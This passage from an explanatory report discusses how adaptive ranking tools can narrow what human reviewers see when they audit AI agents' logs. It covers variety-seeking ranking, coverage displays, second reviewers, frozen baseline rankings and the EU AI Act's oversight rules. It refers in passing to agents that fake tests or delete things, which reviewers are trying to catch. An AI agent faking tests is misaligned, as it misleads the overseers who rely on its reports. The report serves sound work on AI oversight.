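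An organisation that stores both verdicts on each log can make the same count for its own tool if it later learns which verdict was right. When reviewers agree, it can also treat their first verdicts as the more independent evidence. The radiologists who judged first agreed with each other less, as would be expected if the AI's view had moved the others toward the same verdict, but more random error would also lower agreement.

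Hiding the tool's score until the reviewer has decided doesn't change which logs the reviewer opens, so a faked test at place 4,000 stays there. To protect the search as well, reviewers would have to write down what they were looking for and run their own search before seeing any suggestions. The tool can also still learn from reviewers when its score is hidden. Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *DOCUEVAL*, present document evaluation software that requires people to finish their own assessment before seeing the AI's, then feeds their comments on the AI's results back into the system. They demonstrate it on a simulated review of one research paper and don't test its effect on reviewers.

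### Results chosen for variety

A tool can also discount logs that resemble those it has already shown. Search engineers have used one such rule, maximal marginal relevance, since the late 1990s. It picks the next item by the highest value of:

score = λ × (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the closest item already shown)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the rule is an ordinary ranking, and lower values give more weight to novelty.

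Suppose the reviewer has just seen a deletion case. A second deletion case has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.95 to the first case. For a faked test, the similarities are 0.6 and 0.2. With λ at 0.7, the second deletion case scores 0.63 − 0.285 = 0.345 and the faked test scores 0.42 − 0.06 = 0.36, so the faked test comes next. With λ at 0.8, the scores are 0.53 and 0.44, so the deletion case comes next. No setting is obviously right, and a small change can determine whether the reviewer sees the new kind of case.

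Unlike Nguyen and Garnett's method, this rule needs only a measure of similarity, not a list of kinds. But that measure may favor logs that differ in irrelevant ways. A harmless log that shares nothing with the deletion case and has a similarity of 0.5 to the question scores 0.35, which is higher than the second deletion case. The tool might also count a long log and a short one as different when both show deletions. And if learning has reduced the faked test's similarity to the question to 0.3, its score falls to 0.15, too low for the rule to select it despite its difference from the deletion case. Computing that similarity from the original assignment, not the revised query, would help.

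The evidence is indirect because neither Nguyen and Garnett's simulations nor Leung and Urminsky's experiments with broader search results tested whether reviewers find more kinds of misconduct. The simulations did show that seeking variety can reduce the number of finds.

### Displays of coverage

A coverage display shows reviewers which parts of the collection they have looked at, without changing the results. In the log example, it might show that deletions make up 30% of the collection's flagged actions but 80% of what the reviewer has opened.

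In *Lumos*, Narechania, Coscia and colleagues (2021) built a display of this kind and tested it on 24 people, who explored data on 709 films to advise a production company. Half saw colours marking the films and attributes they had already examined, and charts comparing what they had examined with the whole dataset. Many noticed gaps in their exploration. One realised they had not looked at any dramas, and another saw that they had neglected R-rated films and filtered for them.

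Yet the two groups looked at about the same number of different films, 35 with the display and 34 without it. Those with the display used fewer of the nine attributes, 7.2 compared with 8.7. With 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but there was also little sign over time that people corrected an imbalance after seeing it. One participant looked at the warnings and remarked, "this is so biased but whatever." Another was drawn back to films they had already visited.

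An earlier system, HindSight, had better results. The Lumos paper reports that HindSight's users tended to explore more of the data, and *Toward a Bias-Aware Future for Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Coscia, Chau and Endert, 2020) cites the system as evidence that showing people their history can change what they do. The difference in results may come from the design or the task. Coscia and colleagues propose going further, with software that responds when it detects a bias. This would make the display more like a tool that chooses results for variety.

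A display can show neglect only in categories that somebody has defined. If the categories are file type, agent and date, a reviewer can cover all of them evenly and never open a faked test. The display also can't distinguish neglect from a sensible decision to skip something. It measures attention by clicks or by where the mouse rests, and people can change both to influence what it shows. One Lumos participant became careful not to touch points that would skew the chart.

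### A second reviewer with a separate profile

Two reviewers who work from unrelated rankings of the logs miss fewer serious logs between them than two who share a ranking. An organisation could therefore let each reviewer's tool learn separately, brief the reviewers differently, and then have each read some logs that only the other's tool had ranked highly.

The closest experiment, reported in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), tested second opinions on an AI's advice. People who saw a second opinion followed the AI's wrong recommendations less often, but they also rejected more of its right ones. Both effects were stronger when the second opinion disagreed with the AI more often. Whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI model made no detectable difference. Everyone judged the same cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second profile would find different logs.

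Adding a second reviewer with a separate profile takes about twice the reading, or halves the depth if the team's hours are fixed. It also helps less if the two profiles are related. Two tools built on the same model start with the same ranking, and colleagues who share an idea of misconduct will train them in the same direction. The team can test for this with planted logs. If the second reviewer mostly misses the same ones as the first, the profiles aren't independent in practice.

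### A second ranking that never learns

To find out how learning has changed the tool, the team can keep a copy from the first day, run both versions on the same logs, and compare the results. Studies of AI assistants measure narrowing in much the same way, by comparing answers with and without memory.

Suppose each version picks 800 logs and 600 appear on both lists. The team reads 50 of the 200 that only the frozen version picked and finds five serious ones, which suggests about 20 in the whole group. If the 200 that only the learning version picked contain 60 serious logs, learning has improved the ranking overall. But if most of the 20 involve faked tests and none of the 60 do, learning has also made the tool worse at finding faked tests.

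The comparison also helps the reviewer apply Kotzen's rule, which requires knowing how the tool selected its logs. If the share of deletion cases rises on both lists, the agents have probably changed. If it rises only on the learning tool's list, the reviewer's selections are more likely the cause.

Reading 50 extra logs takes little work compared with adding a second reviewer, and each one is more likely to contain a serious problem than a randomly chosen log. However, the two versions share any blind spots the tool had on the first day, so a kind of misconduct that both rank low never appears in the comparison. Only a random audit or an outside report would reveal it. When agents start using new tools or new wording, the frozen copy may also rank their logs badly for reasons unrelated to learning, so the team has to replace it periodically with a new version built from the written assignment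 and not from the reviewers' clicks.

### Records and resets

All these comparisons are easier if the software records which logs it showed, in what order, and with which version of the profile. Without this record, nobody can later tell whether the reviewer skipped a log or the software never showed it, and engineers can't apply inverse propensity weighting. The DOCUEVAL software similarly records each run and its settings so that users can compare alternative setups. Someone still has to examine the record to detect a problem, and recording every click could make reviewers feel watched and change how they search.

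A reset deletes the profile and returns the tool to its starting point. It helps when a reviewer switches from reviewing deletions to reviewing leaks, because memory systems often keep applying outdated preferences. But the reviewer's habits stay the same and could restore much of the slant within one batch, as a single update did under Rocchio's rule. Resetting one profile also can't undo what a shared model has already learned from that reviewer's ratings.

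### What European law requires

The EU AI Act addresses both over-reliance and feedback loops, but only in AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able, among other things, to disregard or reverse its output and to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

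*Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. Developers must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The article doesn't prescribe random audits or any other particular method.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, sets the current dates:

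| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

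The duty on feedback loops also may not cover the tools that overseers use. If a company uses a high-risk system for hiring and an adaptive assistant to rank that system's logs, Article 15 plainly covers the hiring system, but it covers the assistant only if the assistant is itself high-risk.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers, even though automation bias also depends on design and on the setting in which people work. They add that a duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. Awareness may also not be enough, since participants in the Lumos experiment became more aware of their habits without clearly changing them. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

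Article 14 sets a more concrete rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Before anyone acts on an identification, at least two competent people must separately verify it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The rule protects against false matches because the two people can reject a match the system proposed, but they can't find the right person if the system didn't propose that person.
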